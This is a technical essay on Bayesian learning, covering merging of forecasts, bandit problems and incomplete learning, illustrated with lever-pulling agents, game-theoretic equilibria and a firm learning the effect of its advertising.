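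Suppose Ann forecasts with ρ, a mixture over some list of programs that her computer can handle. Ben puts half his weight on ρ and half on a program that prints x, a sequence in which ρ never gives the next symbol a probability above 0.5. Both predictors are computable, and Ben's list is only one program longer. If the data follow x, then after ten symbols Ben's posterior for the extra program is at least 0.999, so he gives the next symbol at least that probability, while Ann still gives it at most 0.5. Their disagreement about whether the data will continue to follow x starts at one half and grows towards one. If Ann then adds a program that defeats Ben's predictor in the same way, each of them gives positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out, and absolute continuity fails in both directions. Neth draws on work by Nielsen and Stewart to make the same point, that shared evidence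 can increase disagreement between such forecasters.

One of several replies Neth considers is to restrict which approximations count. Ann and Ben could agree to mix over the same class of hypotheses, chosen so that a computer can list them, such as those whose programs use only loops of a length fixed in advance. Any two mixtures that give positive weight to every member of this class are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so their forecasts would merge. But the class omits some computable sequences, and something other than computability has to justify choosing it, so the arbitrary choice is now that of the class rather than the weights.

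Another reply is that approximations are only tools for estimating the ideal predictor, so if Ann and Ben disagree forever, at least one of them has approximated it badly. But they can't find out who by checking against the ideal predictor, because no program can compute it. And a guarantee that ideal predictors converge is of little use to people who can run only approximations.

The remaining option is to accept, as Savage did, that a prior expresses a person's own opinion. This is consistent, but it gives up much of the reason for wanting a universal prior.

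The dilemma seems to limit what the convergence theorem can justify, though its practical importance is less clear. A data source that follows Putnam's recipe has to run the predictor at every step and then do the opposite of what it predicts, and most data don't arise that way. But a crude approximation may leave out ordinary regularities, and then the predictor can fail even without an adversary.

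### Whose probability?

Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, raises a different worry, about the words "with probability one". In the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the probability is that of one of the two forecasters. On a Bayesian reading, the theorem means that this forecaster is certain the two will come to agree, which gives no assurance about the actual data unless the forecaster's beliefs are right.

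Vovk also objects to the demand for absolute continuity. He imagines two forecasters who agree about everything except two events. One gives the first event a probability of one in a million and the second a probability of zero, and the other does the reverse. Absolute continuity fails in both directions, so the theorem does not apply even though the forecasters agree about almost everything. This gap is easy to narrow. If a forecaster sets aside the event that only they consider possible, absolute continuity is restored, so each should expect agreement with a probability of at least 999,999 in a million. This does not settle the question of whose probability that is.

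His own theorem avoids it by extending the betting game to forecasts of the entire future. Each forecaster sets prices for tickets that pay out if the next m observations match a given string, and a sceptic can buy tickets from each of them. Whenever the forecasts differ by more than some tolerance, the sceptic finds an m at which the difference shows and buys tickets that are certain, after m steps, to have raised the product of the sceptic's capitals against the two forecasters by a fixed factor. On every sequence, either the forecasts converge in total variation or the sceptic's capital against at least one forecaster grows without limit. The theorem doesn't require a true distribution or absolute continuity. Vovk acknowledges that it gives no rate of convergence.

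In Ann and Ben's example, someone who bets on x at Ann's original odds at least doubles their money with every symbol, and has over a thousand times their stake after ten. The data therefore discredit Ann's forecasts, even though Bayes' rule does not make her change her mind.

### Agreement about forecasts without agreement about hypotheses

Some disagreements leave no such trace, because the data bear on neither side. Divide Bayes' rule for one hypothesis by Bayes' rule for another. The mixture ξ(x) cancels, which leaves

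w(ν₁ | x) / w(ν₂ | x) = [w(ν₁) / w(ν₂)] · [ν₁(x) / ν₂(x)].

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If ν₁ and ν₂ give the same probability to everything observed, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds never change.

Suppose two people watch the right lever, and another lever is in a locked room where nobody pulls it. The right lever pays 70% of the time under both ν₁ and ν₂, but the locked one pays 90% of the time under ν₁ and 10% under ν₂. One observer starts with odds of 9 to 1 for ν₁, the other with 9 to 1 for ν₂. After a million pulls of the right lever, each observer's odds are the same as before. The choice of reference machine can also create such a difference. If the program for ν₁ is ten bits shorter than the program for ν₂ on one machine and ten bits longer on another, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in opposite directions, and pulls of the right lever don't change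 them.

None of this affects the forecasts. The mixture's forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by the posterior. If ν₁ and ν₂ both give the next symbol probability f, together they contribute

[w(ν₁ | x) + w(ν₂ | x)] · f,

so only their combined weight counts. Shifting prior weight from one to the other changes no forecast of the right lever, now or later.

Learning which hypothesis is true is therefore different from coming to agree about future data, and Liang states them as separate propositions. People who watch a single coin of unknown bias do both, because different biases produce different data. But *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that if people are even slightly unsure how the data depend on the thing they want to know, their beliefs about it can remain substantially different after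 infinitely many observations, even if they come to agree about future data.

For example, suppose two observers are judging whether a machine is new or worn. Both expect new machines to pay about 70% of the time and worn ones about 30%, and both start with even odds. This machine turns out to pay 60% of the time. One observer thinks a rate of 60% is four times as likely for a new machine as for a worn one, while the other thinks the reverse. Once they have seen enough pulls to learn the rate, more pulls don't help them tell whether the machine is new, so one observer stays near 80% for "new" and the other near 20%. Both forecast the next pull at 0.6. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) describes an earlier theorem showing that beliefs can't move in opposite directions like this when there are finitely many possible answers on a single scale. The literature it reviews suggests that, for beliefs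 to diverge this way, people must also be uncertain about something else, which here is how often each kind of machine pays.

Predictors who only forecast the right lever can disagree forever about the lever in the locked room without making their forecasts any worse, but an agent with a key to the room would have to act on its beliefs about that lever.

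## What changes when the learner chooses what it observes?

A predictor that guesses wrong still sees the correct symbol, so it can work out how any other guess would have scored. An agent choosing between two levers learns less from each step. If it pulls the left lever, it learns whether that lever gave a reward, but not whether the right one would have.

Part of the convergence result still holds when the learner chooses what it observes. An agent that gives the true environment a positive weight learns to predict what follows from the actions it takes (on-policy prediction), but its predictions about what would follow from other actions (off-policy prediction) may stay wrong forever.

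### Predicting the results of one's own policy

Write μ^π(h) for the probability of the history h when the policy π acts in the environment μ:

μ^π(h) = product over all steps of π(action | past) · μ(percept | past, action).

An agent that knows its own policy but not the environment expects the history h with probability

ξ^π(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν^π(h), summed over all environments ν.

The dominance inequality follows as it did for predictors:

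ξ^π(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ^π(h) for every finite history h.

The weight w(μ) is the same, and histories take the place of sequences.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use an imaginary observer to turn the agent's problem into a prediction problem. The observer watches the agent and its environment and forecasts everything that happens, including the agent's actions. It knows the agent's policy π and starts with weight w(ν) on each hypothesis ν^π. Because it takes no actions, it is an ordinary sequence predictor. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, its forecasts of the entire future merge with the truth, with probability one under μ^π.

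The agent shares these forecasts because the policy's action probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving the observer and the agent with the same posterior after every history. The agent's forecasts of its own future therefore also merge with the truth, as long as it keeps following π. Cohen and colleagues apply the argument to an agent that sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, but the argument works for any policy.

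We can treat the policy as fixed even though the agent changes its behaviour as it learns, because a policy specifies how the agent acts after every possible history. For example, AIXI's prior, discount factor and way of breaking ties determine its whole policy before the first percept arrives.

Accurate forecasts also give accurate values. The value of a policy is the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1, and if two forecasts of the future are within a total variation distance of 0.02, their expected values of any such quantity differ by at most 0.02. Since the distance tends to zero,

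V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 with probability one under μ^π.

The agent's estimate of how much reward its own policy will bring converges to the true value with probability one. Hutter proved a weaker version in 2005, with convergence on average. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves convergence with probability one and extends the result to some forecasters that do not dominate the truth. If the forecasts converge over any fixed number of steps and the agent's effective horizon stays bounded, the values converge too, because rewards beyond the horizon carry little weight.

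The extension matters for the two learners at the levers because their priors are densities and so do not dominate the truth. If they keep pulling the right lever, their forecasts for the next few hundred pulls still converge, and rewards beyond that have little weight for an agent with γ = 0.99.

### Errors that cost the agent nothing in surprise

The earlier bound on total error also carries over, and it shows exactly where the guarantee stops. Let d(h, a) be the relative entropy between the true and the forecast probabilities of the next percept, after history h and action a. The policy's probabilities cancel in the ratio μ^π(h)/ξ^π(h), so the derivation for predictors now gives

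expected value of Σ π(a | h) · d(h, a) ≤ ln (1/w(μ)),

where the sum runs over all steps and all actions, and the expectation is over histories that π generates in μ.

The factor π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes the action. If the agent takes an action at every step, its errors about that action must shrink to zero. If it never takes the action, the factor is zero, so errors of any size add nothing to the sum. If an agent gives every action a probability of at least 1% at every step, its total expected error about each action is at most 100 · ln(1/w(μ)), which is about 6,930 when w(μ) = 2^(−100). Such an agent eventually learns the immediate effect of each single action, because it keeps trying all of them.

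The convergence theorem holds for every policy, including a better one that the agent is neglecting. For that policy, though, it guarantees convergence with probability one only over the histories that the policy would generate. The agent's own history may be one that the better policy could never have produced, so the guarantee may not cover it.

An agent can therefore know the value of its own policy and still be following a bad one. Suppose another policy would earn more in the true environment, but the agent's mixture predicts that it would earn less. The agent has no reason to follow that policy, so it may never get the data that would correct the prediction.

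Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, separates the two kinds of error. For each environment ν, take the policy that is best in ν, and compare its value in ν with the agent's current estimate of that policy's value. The exploration potential is the average size of this discrepancy, weighted by the agent's posterior over environments. An agent that follows the policy it currently rates highest then loses, compared with the best policy for the true environment, at most

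error about its own policy's value + exploration potential / posterior weight of the true environment.

The first term goes to zero by on-policy convergence. The second goes to zero only if the agent explores enough, and an agent that just follows the policy it rates highest generally doesn't.

### The pessimist takes over the levers

With its Beta(1,9) prior, the pessimist expects a reward of 0.1 from pulling the right lever and 0.5 from pulling the left. It therefore expects to give up 0.4 in reward if it pulls the right lever once instead of the left.

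The pull might still be worth making for the information. To put an upper limit on what the information could be worth, suppose that a single pull revealed p exactly. The pessimist would then use the right lever for ever if p turned out to be above 0.5, gaining p − 0.5 per step, and otherwise go back to the left lever and gain nothing. Its expected gain per step is the average of max(p − 0.5, 0) under its prior. Under Beta(1,9), the probability that p exceeds x is (1 − x)^9, and integrating this from 0.5 to 1 gives

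E[max(p − 0.5, 0)] = 0.5^10 / 10 = 1/10,240.

The gains begin one step after the pull and continue for ever, so their discounted total is at most

γ/(1 − γ) · 1/10,240.

This is less than 0.4 whenever γ/(1 − γ) is below 4,096, or equivalently when γ is below 4096/4097 (about 0.99976). For every such γ, the pessimist pulls the left lever. The result gives it no information about the right lever, so at the next step it faces the same calculation and makes the same choice. It never pulls the right lever, which pays 0.7, and so keeps forecasting 0.1 for it.

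This can happen even when the pessimist plans far ahead. At γ = 0.99, the information is worth at most 0.0097, about a fortieth of what the pessimist expects to lose by getting it. At γ = 0.999, it is worth at most 0.098. An agent at the threshold looks roughly 12,000 steps ahead, if we again ignore the last 5% of the weight.

The true threshold is higher still, because a single pull provides very little information. A success on the first pull would raise the pessimist's forecast only from 0.10 to 0.18. The quickest way to raise it above 0.5 is nine successes in a row, which the pessimist gives a probability of 1 in 48,620, although the true probability is about 1 in 25.

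Given its prior, the pessimist is making no mistake, because it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, including the value of information. It expects 0.5 per pull from its own policy and gets that on average, so its on-policy value estimate is right from the start. But it forgoes 0.2 per pull, and it cannot learn this from anything it observes.

The pessimist's exploration potential is also tiny. It thinks there is 1 chance in 512 that the right lever is the better one, and it makes no error about the value of the left lever, so the average discrepancy is 9/10,240, or less than 0.001. By its own beliefs, almost nothing is left worth learning. But Leike's bound divides this figure by the weight on the truth, and a density gives the exact value 0.7 zero weight, so the bound guarantees nothing here even though the figure is small.

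An overestimate of the right lever would not have lasted. An agent with the prior Beta(9,1), which has a mean of 0.9, would pull the right lever because it looks better than the left one. If the right lever really pays only 30% of the time, 20 pulls might yield 6 successes, which would lower the agent's forecast to 15/30, or 0.5. After that, only the hope of learning something useful could keep the agent pulling it much longer. An agent tests an overestimate by acting on it, but it can leave an underestimate untested because the low estimate is its reason for not acting.

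### Two agents with no data in common

Suppose the open-minded learner has a pair of levers identical to the pessimist's. It expects 0.5 from either, so trying the right lever first doesn't lower its expected immediate reward, and the result might be useful. It therefore starts with the right lever. An unlucky run may make it switch to the left, but if it keeps pulling the right lever, its forecast for that lever tends to 0.7, while the pessimist's remains at 0.1.

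Neither learner has ruled out what the other believes. When they only predicted, their predictions merged, because the pessimist's prior mattered less with every pull of the right lever it saw. Now that the pessimist chooses the lever, its prior leads it never to pull the right one, so it never sees the evidence that could outweigh that prior.

Let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be the two learners' mixtures, and π₁ and π₂ their policies. If both learners watch the same policy π, the comparison is between ξ₁^π and ξ₂^π, and for these two learners the forecasts merge. If they act separately, π₁ generates one learner's history and π₂ generates the other's. The pessimist's history begins with a pull of the left lever and the open-minded learner's with a pull of the right lever, so each history has probability zero under the other agent's policy. The merging theorem doesn't cover this comparison because there is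 no common sequence on which their forecasts could merge.

If the pessimist had watched the open-minded learner play, the two would have come to agree about all future pulls. Who chose the lever doesn't matter, because the policy's probabilities cancel when the pessimist updates its beliefs. Suppose the open-minded learner stays on the right lever and it pays 14 times in the first 20 pulls. The pessimist's forecast for that lever is then 15/30, equal to the left lever's, and one more success would make it willing to pull the right lever for immediate reward alone. About twenty observations of another learner's pulls would therefore be enough to remove a disagreement that otherwise lasts forever.

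Leike and Hutter trace the same difficulty in AIXI to the start of the agent's life, when it knows least and relies most on its prior. Because it discounts future reward, it also has an incentive to start collecting reward as soon as possible. If it explores too little as a result, the prior's bias remains.

### Learning what other players will do

Game theorists have studied the same problem for agents who learn about one another. A strategy in a repeated game, like a policy, is a plan for how to move after every possible history. Each player can treat the other players' strategies as its unknown environment.

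Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who start with beliefs about one another's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs are compatible with the true strategies, the players eventually predict future play accurately. This compatibility is a form of absolute continuity, which is a demanding condition. The argument is the same as for the outside observer. The conclusion is somewhat stronger than for two agents at separate levers, because all the players see the same moves, so their forecasts of play also merge with one another.

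Kalai and Lehrer also show that if the players know their own payoffs and maximise expected payoff, their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. This result may seem too strong, because a best response depends on what would happen after other moves, and the players have learned only about the moves they make.

In one example, two shops each set a high or low price every week, and each sees the other's choice. While both prices are high, the first shop earns 0.5 a week. It believes that if it cut its price, the second shop would start a lasting price war, leaving it with 0.1 a week. In fact, the second shop would keep its price high because its costs are too high to profit at the low price, and the first shop would earn 0.7 a week.

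The first shop keeps its price high and correctly forecasts next week's prices every week. Play would look the same in a Nash equilibrium in which the second shop did plan a price war, a plan that would never cost it anything because nobody cuts prices. Play can therefore converge to equilibrium play without the players learning each other's strategies, although here the second shop's actual plan is different and the first shop is forgoing 0.2 a week.

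Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium concept that reflects what players can learn from play. Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about the moves that actually occur but may be wrong about what would happen after other moves. Players never see anything that contradicts their beliefs, so they can keep playing the same way indefinitely. The pessimist at the levers is in the same position, with a machine in place of an opponent.

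Unlike machines, opponents have interests. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refine the concept by having players use information about their opponents' payoffs when they form beliefs about behaviour off the path. If the first shop knew its rival's costs, it could work out that the rival had nothing to gain from a price war, and cut its price without having seen how the rival reacts. The pessimist can't reason about the right lever in this way, so it can learn about the lever only by pulling it or watching someone else pull it.

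### When mistaken beliefs change the outcome

In the shop example, mistaken beliefs still led to a Nash equilibrium, but with more players, such beliefs can sustain behaviour that no Nash equilibrium allows.

Suppose two partners share a fund. In each round, they collect 1 each if both leave it alone. If either breaks it open, an arbitrator gives 3 to one partner and nothing to the other, without knowing who broke it open. Each partner is convinced that the arbitrator would favour the other. Neither breaks the fund open, so the arbitrator never rules, and the partners keep their conflicting beliefs even though they have observed the same events from the beginning.

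The partners' beliefs can't both be right. If the arbitrator favours the first partner with probability q, breaking the fund open is worth 3q to the first partner and 3(1 − q) to the second. These add up to 3, so at least one of them is 1.5 or more, which is greater than the 1 that each partner gets from leaving the fund alone. With correct beliefs, at least one partner would therefore break it open. The arrangement is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, and no Nash equilibrium produces the same play.

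Kalai and Lehrer's players avoid this problem because they all see who made each move. We can construct a Nash equilibrium with the same play by having the others respond to each player's deviation in the way that player feared. But the arbitrator doesn't know who broke the fund open, so a single plan would have to do what each partner feared.

More patient players have more reason to test such beliefs. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, Fudenberg and He (2026) study populations whose members meet new opponents in every period, learn from their own matches, and are eventually replaced by newcomers with no experience. For a broad class of priors, they prove that play approaches a Nash equilibrium as the players become more patient and longer-lived. Earlier results required lifetimes to grow faster than patience, and the new theorem removes that condition.

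In their setting, unlike with the levers, a learner's willingness to experiment can change the thing it is learning about. In one of their examples, a seller chooses the quality of a product, which a buyer can judge only by buying it repeatedly. When buyer and seller have the same discount factor, the seller's best choice of quality approaches zero as they become very impatient and one half as they become very patient. A buyer who won't experiment is therefore offered a worse product and also knows less about it.

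The prior still matters in the patient limit. Fudenberg and He construct a three-player game in which play stays away from every Nash equilibrium at every level of patience and every lifetime. The priors in this game do not look dogmatic, because their densities are positive throughout the interior of the range of possibilities and different opponents' behavior is independent under them. But they link what one opponent does in one situation to what the same opponent would do in another. The evidence players gather about the situations they see makes experiments elsewhere look less and less attractive.

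The pessimist's observations of the left lever did not change its opinion of the right one. But when beliefs are linked in this way, accurate data about the actions a player takes can make its mistaken beliefs about the actions it doesn't take harder to correct.

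## Why would an optimal learner stop experimenting for good?

A learner can stop experimenting for good even without an unusually gloomy prior. The pessimist never pulls the right lever, but the open-minded learner, which has a flat prior and starts with that lever, can also abandon it permanently after a few bad pulls. This can happen even when the right lever is better and the learner plans ahead perfectly. Economists call this outcome incomplete learning, meaning that the learner never discovers the truth because it stops making informative choices.

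### One failure can be enough

When a learner tries an option that looks worse, it gives up some expected reward once, but any gain from better choices repeats at every later step, though later gains are discounted. A result has no value to the learner if it wouldn't change its later choices.

Suppose the open-minded learner's first pull of the right lever fails. Its beliefs move from Beta(1,1) to Beta(1,2), and its forecast for the lever falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The left lever still pays half the time, so another pull of the right one costs 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. To put a ceiling on the value of the information, suppose again that a single pull would reveal p exactly. The expected gain per later step would then be

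E[max(p − 0.5, 0)] = 0.5³ / 3 = 1/24,

and the discounted total would be at most γ/(1 − γ) · 1/24. This is less than 1/6 whenever γ is below 0.8, so a learner that impatient switches to the left lever and, like the pessimist, stays there for ever. If p is 0.7, the first pull fails with probability 0.3, so the learner abandons the better lever with probability at least 0.3.

More patient learners need a longer losing streak, but the same ceiling shows that there is always one long enough.

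| Failures in a row at the start | Cost of another pull | Most it could gain per later step | Learner quits if γ is below | Chance of the streak if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/24 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/64 | 0.941 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 1/160 | 0.980 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/384 | 0.992 | 0.008 |

With each further failure, the loss from trying the lever again rises towards 0.5, while the possible gain more than halves. So for every γ below 1, some finite run of failures makes the learner stop trying the lever for good, and any lever that sometimes fails can produce that run. At γ = 0.99, four failures are enough.

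As with the pessimist, these thresholds are cautious. After one failure, the learner in fact quits at any γ up to about 0.9.

### How much is the prior and how much is luck?

For γ between 0 and 0.8, the learner pulls the right lever until its failures outnumber its successes, then abandons it for good. To see why, suppose every pull moved the forecast up or down by the same amount with equal probability. With the forecast one step below 0.5, another pull would be worthwhile only if γ exceeded 0.8. Real pulls move the forecast by smaller and smaller amounts, so they are worth even less.

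This gives the exact chance that the learner abandons a lever with p = 0.7. Let x be the chance that failures ever get ahead by one. Either the first pull fails, or it succeeds and the learner must then lose ground by one twice, so

x = 0.3 + 0.7x².

The relevant solution is x = 3/7, or about 0.43. Among a hundred learners with the same flat prior and the same pair of levers, about 43 will end up on the worse lever and forever forecast less than 0.5 for the better one. The other 57 or so will stay with the better lever and learn its true rate. Because all of them started with the same prior, the two groups differ only by luck.

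The prior determines how much bad luck it takes to make the learner quit, because the learner leaves when the second number of its Beta distribution exceeds the first. A learner that starts from Beta(2,1) quits if its failures ever outnumber its successes by two, which happens with probability (3/7)², or about 0.18. From Beta(9,1), failures have to outnumber successes by nine, and the chance is about 1 in 2,000. The pessimist starts from Beta(1,9), which is already past the quitting point, so it leaves before the first pull.

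By averaging over its flat prior, the open-minded learner can calculate in advance that there is a 19% chance that the right lever is better and it will still settle on the left one. It therefore expects to lose about 0.028 per step in the long run. It accepts this risk because, when γ is below 0.8, experimenting more would lose more discounted reward than it would gain.

### The Gittins index

With one known lever and one unknown lever, the learner only has to decide when to stop trying the unknown one. Choosing among several unknown levers looks much harder, because the value of trying one seems to depend on everything the learner believes about the others. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) repeats Peter Whittle's story that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it on Germany.

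John Gittins found a way to evaluate each lever separately, by comparing it with an imaginary alternative that pays a fixed amount λ at every step. The learner can switch to the alternative whenever it likes. If λ is high, the learner takes the fixed payment at once. If λ is low, it tries the lever first. The lever's Gittins index is the λ at which these two choices are equally good. The best policy is always to pull the lever with the highest current index. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2017) explains that this reduces a problem with many arms to a set of problems with one safe arm and one risky arm. The method requires geometric discounting, levers that tell the learner nothing about one another, and levers that don't change while nobody is pulling them.

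At γ = 0.9, a lever with the prior Beta(1,1) has an index of about 0.70, although its expected reward is only 0.50. The extra 0.20 is the expected reward the learner would give up for the chance to find out that the lever is good. After one failure, the index is about 0.50 and the expected reward is 0.33, so γ = 0.9 is close to the true threshold for quitting. After two failures, the index is 0.38.

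The index also helps explain how a learner with several unknown levers gets stuck. A lever's index doesn't change while the lever goes unused, so the learner returns to it only if the current lever performs badly enough. If the current lever keeps performing well, its index settles at its true success rate, and the learner has no reason to switch as long as that rate is higher than the other levers' indices. One of those levers may have a true success rate well above its index, because the learner left it after an unlucky run.

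Whether this counts as a failure depends on the standard. Jacko distinguishes three schools of bandit research. The school that follows Herbert Robbins puts finding the better arm first and considers lost reward only afterwards. The Gittins school trades learning against earning, with the discount factor setting the relative weights, so a learner that is optimal by its standard may be right never to find out which arm is better.

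### Sellers who never learn their own demand

The economic literature on incomplete learning began with pricing. A seller who does not know how customers respond to a price has to charge it to find out. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* credits Michael Rothschild with observing that this is often a two-armed bandit problem. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and discounts future profit. He showed that even a seller who follows an optimal policy may never learn the truth about demand.

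An optimal seller can fail to learn the true demand curve even when it is not limited to a finite set of prices and could experiment cheaply by changing its price a cent at a time. In *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984), the seller can choose any price in a range and knows that one of two straight-line demand curves is the true one. For some pairs of curves, an optimal seller has a positive probability of never learning which. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) stresses that discounting is crucial to this result. It also uses a simpler seller, who considers only the next customer, to show why learning fails.

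In one of their examples, a customer offered the price c buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9c under the first hypothesis and 0.8 − 0.3c under the second. At a price of 1, both hypotheses give a probability of 0.5, so the seller learns nothing from whether the customer buys. If the seller's probability for the second hypothesis is exactly 2/3, then 1 is also the price with the highest expected revenue, so the seller charges 1 forever and that probability never changes.

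Beliefs near 2/3 tend to drift towards it, so the seller can stop learning without starting at exactly 2/3. Suppose the seller's probability is slightly above 2/3. The best price given that belief is slightly above 1, where the two hypotheses' predictions differ a little, so the next customer's decision moves the belief a little. A sale multiplies the distance from 2/3 by about 1.16, and a refusal multiplies it by about 0.84. These outcomes are about equally likely, and one of each multiplies the distance by 1.16 × 0.84 = 0.974. Over many customers, the distance therefore tends to shrink to zero and the price settles at 1, even though the best price would be 0.78 or 1.33 if the seller knew which hypothesis was true.

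Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, put such cases into a general theory. An agent that discounts the future over an infinite horizon controls a random process whose parameters it does not know. Under general conditions its beliefs converge, but the optimal policy leads it to learn the truth completely only in some cases. Beliefs converge because a Bayesian's probability for any hypothesis is a martingale, like the likelihood ratio in the Blackwell–Dubins proof. This guarantee holds with probability one under the agent's own prior. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that an agent with a correct model can go on cycling between actions if the true parameters are exceptional ones to which the prior gives probability zero.

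*Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning* (Kiefer and Nyarko, 1989) proved that both beliefs and actions converge when the outcome is an unknown linear function of the action, without assuming a convenient form of prior such as the Beta. For bandits with independent arms, Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram showed in 1992 that whichever arm an optimal learner is using, it has a positive chance of using that arm forever, even if it has infinitely many others to try. In 2000, Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai extended the incomplete-learning result to a wide class of priors and reward distributions, showing that an optimal learner has a positive chance of using the best arm only finitely many times.

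Few of these researchers could calculate the optimal policy itself. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022) explain in *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* that the state of the problem is the learner's entire posterior, so an exact solution needs a best action for every posterior the learner might hold, which is generally infeasible to compute. As a result, it was unclear for a long time how common incomplete learning is outside simple bandits and specially chosen examples.

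### A firm that learns from its own advertising

Two papers from December 2026 answer that question for one of the most widely used models in statistics, the straight-line regression. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider an agent who chooses a number x from an interval at each step and then observes

outcome = intercept + slope · x + noise.

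The noise is normal with variance 1. The agent knows all this but doesn't know the intercept or the slope. It has a joint normal prior over the two, which gives positive density to every possible pair of values, and it updates this prior by Bayes' rule.

In their main example, a firm changes its advertising by x, at a cost of x²/2, and observes its sales, which average an intercept plus a slope times x. If it knew the slope, it would do best to set x equal to it. Suppose the intercept and slope are both 1, but the firm believes they are 1.25 and 0.5. It chooses x = 0.5 and expects average sales of 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. Actual sales also average 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The firm overestimates its baseline sales and underestimates the effect of advertising, and at x = 0.5 the two errors cancel.

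Economists call such a combination a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The action is best given the belief, and the belief correctly predicts the action's average outcome. For a single agent with a correct model, this is much like a self-confirming equilibrium. The advertising firm has a curve of these equilibria, one for each slope in the permitted range of x, and only one of them has the true slope.

A single value of x can never separate the truth from the rest, since it gives the firm one equation for two unknowns. To learn the slope, the firm has to keep varying x. Kaji and colleagues make this exact with the slope precision τ, which is 1 divided by the variance of the firm's posterior for the slope. Let the gap be the difference between the next x and the average of past ones (with the prior counted as if it were some earlier data). Each step adds approximately

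gap²

to τ, so an action at the average adds nothing. They prove that the firm learns the truth exactly when τ grows without limit. Otherwise its actions converge to a single value, its forecasts of sales at that value become correct, and its estimate of the slope converges to a wrong number.

### Why small changes in belief produce too little variation

A firm that keeps responding to its data can still stop learning about the slope. Noise moves its estimate, the estimate moves x, and the movement of x provides new information. But Kaji and colleagues show that this process dies out, for the same reason that the seller's price settled at 1.

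Take a firm that simply sets x equal to its current estimate of the slope. After a surprise ε in sales, the estimate changes by about ε · gap/τ. When the gap is small, the firm can't tell whether the surprise reflects the slope or the intercept, so it barely revises the slope. The next x moves by the same small amount, while the average of past actions hardly moves at all. Hence

next gap ≈ (1 + ε/τ) · gap.

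With τ = 4, a surprise of +1 multiplies the gap by 1.25 and a surprise of −1 multiplies it by 0.75. After one of each, the gap is 0.94 of its former size. The multiplier averages 1, but its logarithm has a negative average, so the gap typically shrinks over many surprises. As it shrinks, the learner gets less information and makes still smaller revisions.

As τ grows, the multiplier gets closer to 1 and the shrinkage slows, so the gap might stay open long enough for τ to reach infinity. Much of their proof deals with this possibility. They prove that for smooth rules it has probability zero at almost every combination of intercept and slope, provided that the agent's action responds to revisions of the slope that leave its forecast for the current action unchanged.

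The proviso implies, oddly, that an agent's responsiveness to its beliefs prevents it from learning. Kaji and colleagues give a contrasting example in which the agent does learn. It wants the outcome to be as close to zero as possible, so it picks the x at which it predicts zero. If its estimates of the intercept and slope change but it still predicts zero at that x, it doesn't change x. The shrinkage then disappears, and they prove that an agent whose prior is concentrated near one true combination of intercept and slope learns the truth with probability close to one. Its adjustments still get smaller, but slowly enough that the sum of their squares is infinite.

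They also simulated 2,000 advertisers who started with the same prior, centred on the true values, and differed only in the random noise in their sales. After 5,000 steps, 56% overestimated their baseline sales and 44% underestimated them, and their estimates had almost stopped changing. As with the hundred learners at the levers, only luck separated the two groups, but here even the lucky ones did not end up with exactly the true values.

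### Planning ahead does not restore learning

So far, the agents have followed a fixed smooth rule, such as maximising the next reward. An agent that plans ahead values information, so it may vary x on purpose. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves that such an agent still fails to learn whenever its discount factor is below 1.

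A rough calculation for the advertising firm shows why. Suppose its past actions have averaged close to what it now thinks best, and it considers moving x a small distance d away to learn more. The move costs d²/2 in expected profit. It adds about d² to the slope precision, which lowers the variance of the slope from 1/τ by about d²/τ². The firm's expected loss per step from not knowing the slope is half that variance, so the information saves about d²/(2τ²) at each later step. Setting the discounted total against the cost, the experiment pays only if

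γ/(1 − γ) > τ².

The distance d cancels because making the experiment smaller reduces its cost and its benefit in the same proportion. Shrinking an experiment therefore can't make it worth doing. At γ = 0.99, deliberate experiments stop being worth their cost when τ reaches about 10, where the standard deviation of the firm's beliefs about the slope is about 0.3. At γ = 0.9999, they stop being worth it when τ reaches about 100, where the standard deviation is 0.1.

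A proof has to allow for an irregular optimal policy, which may jump between actions or randomise among several equally good ones. Kaji and colleagues show that, once the agent's beliefs are concentrated enough, every optimal action lies very close to the action of some smooth rule. The distance is at most proportional to the square of the remaining uncertainty about the average outcome plus the gap. An error that small cannot stop the gap from shrinking, so their results for smooth rules also hold for the optimal policy.

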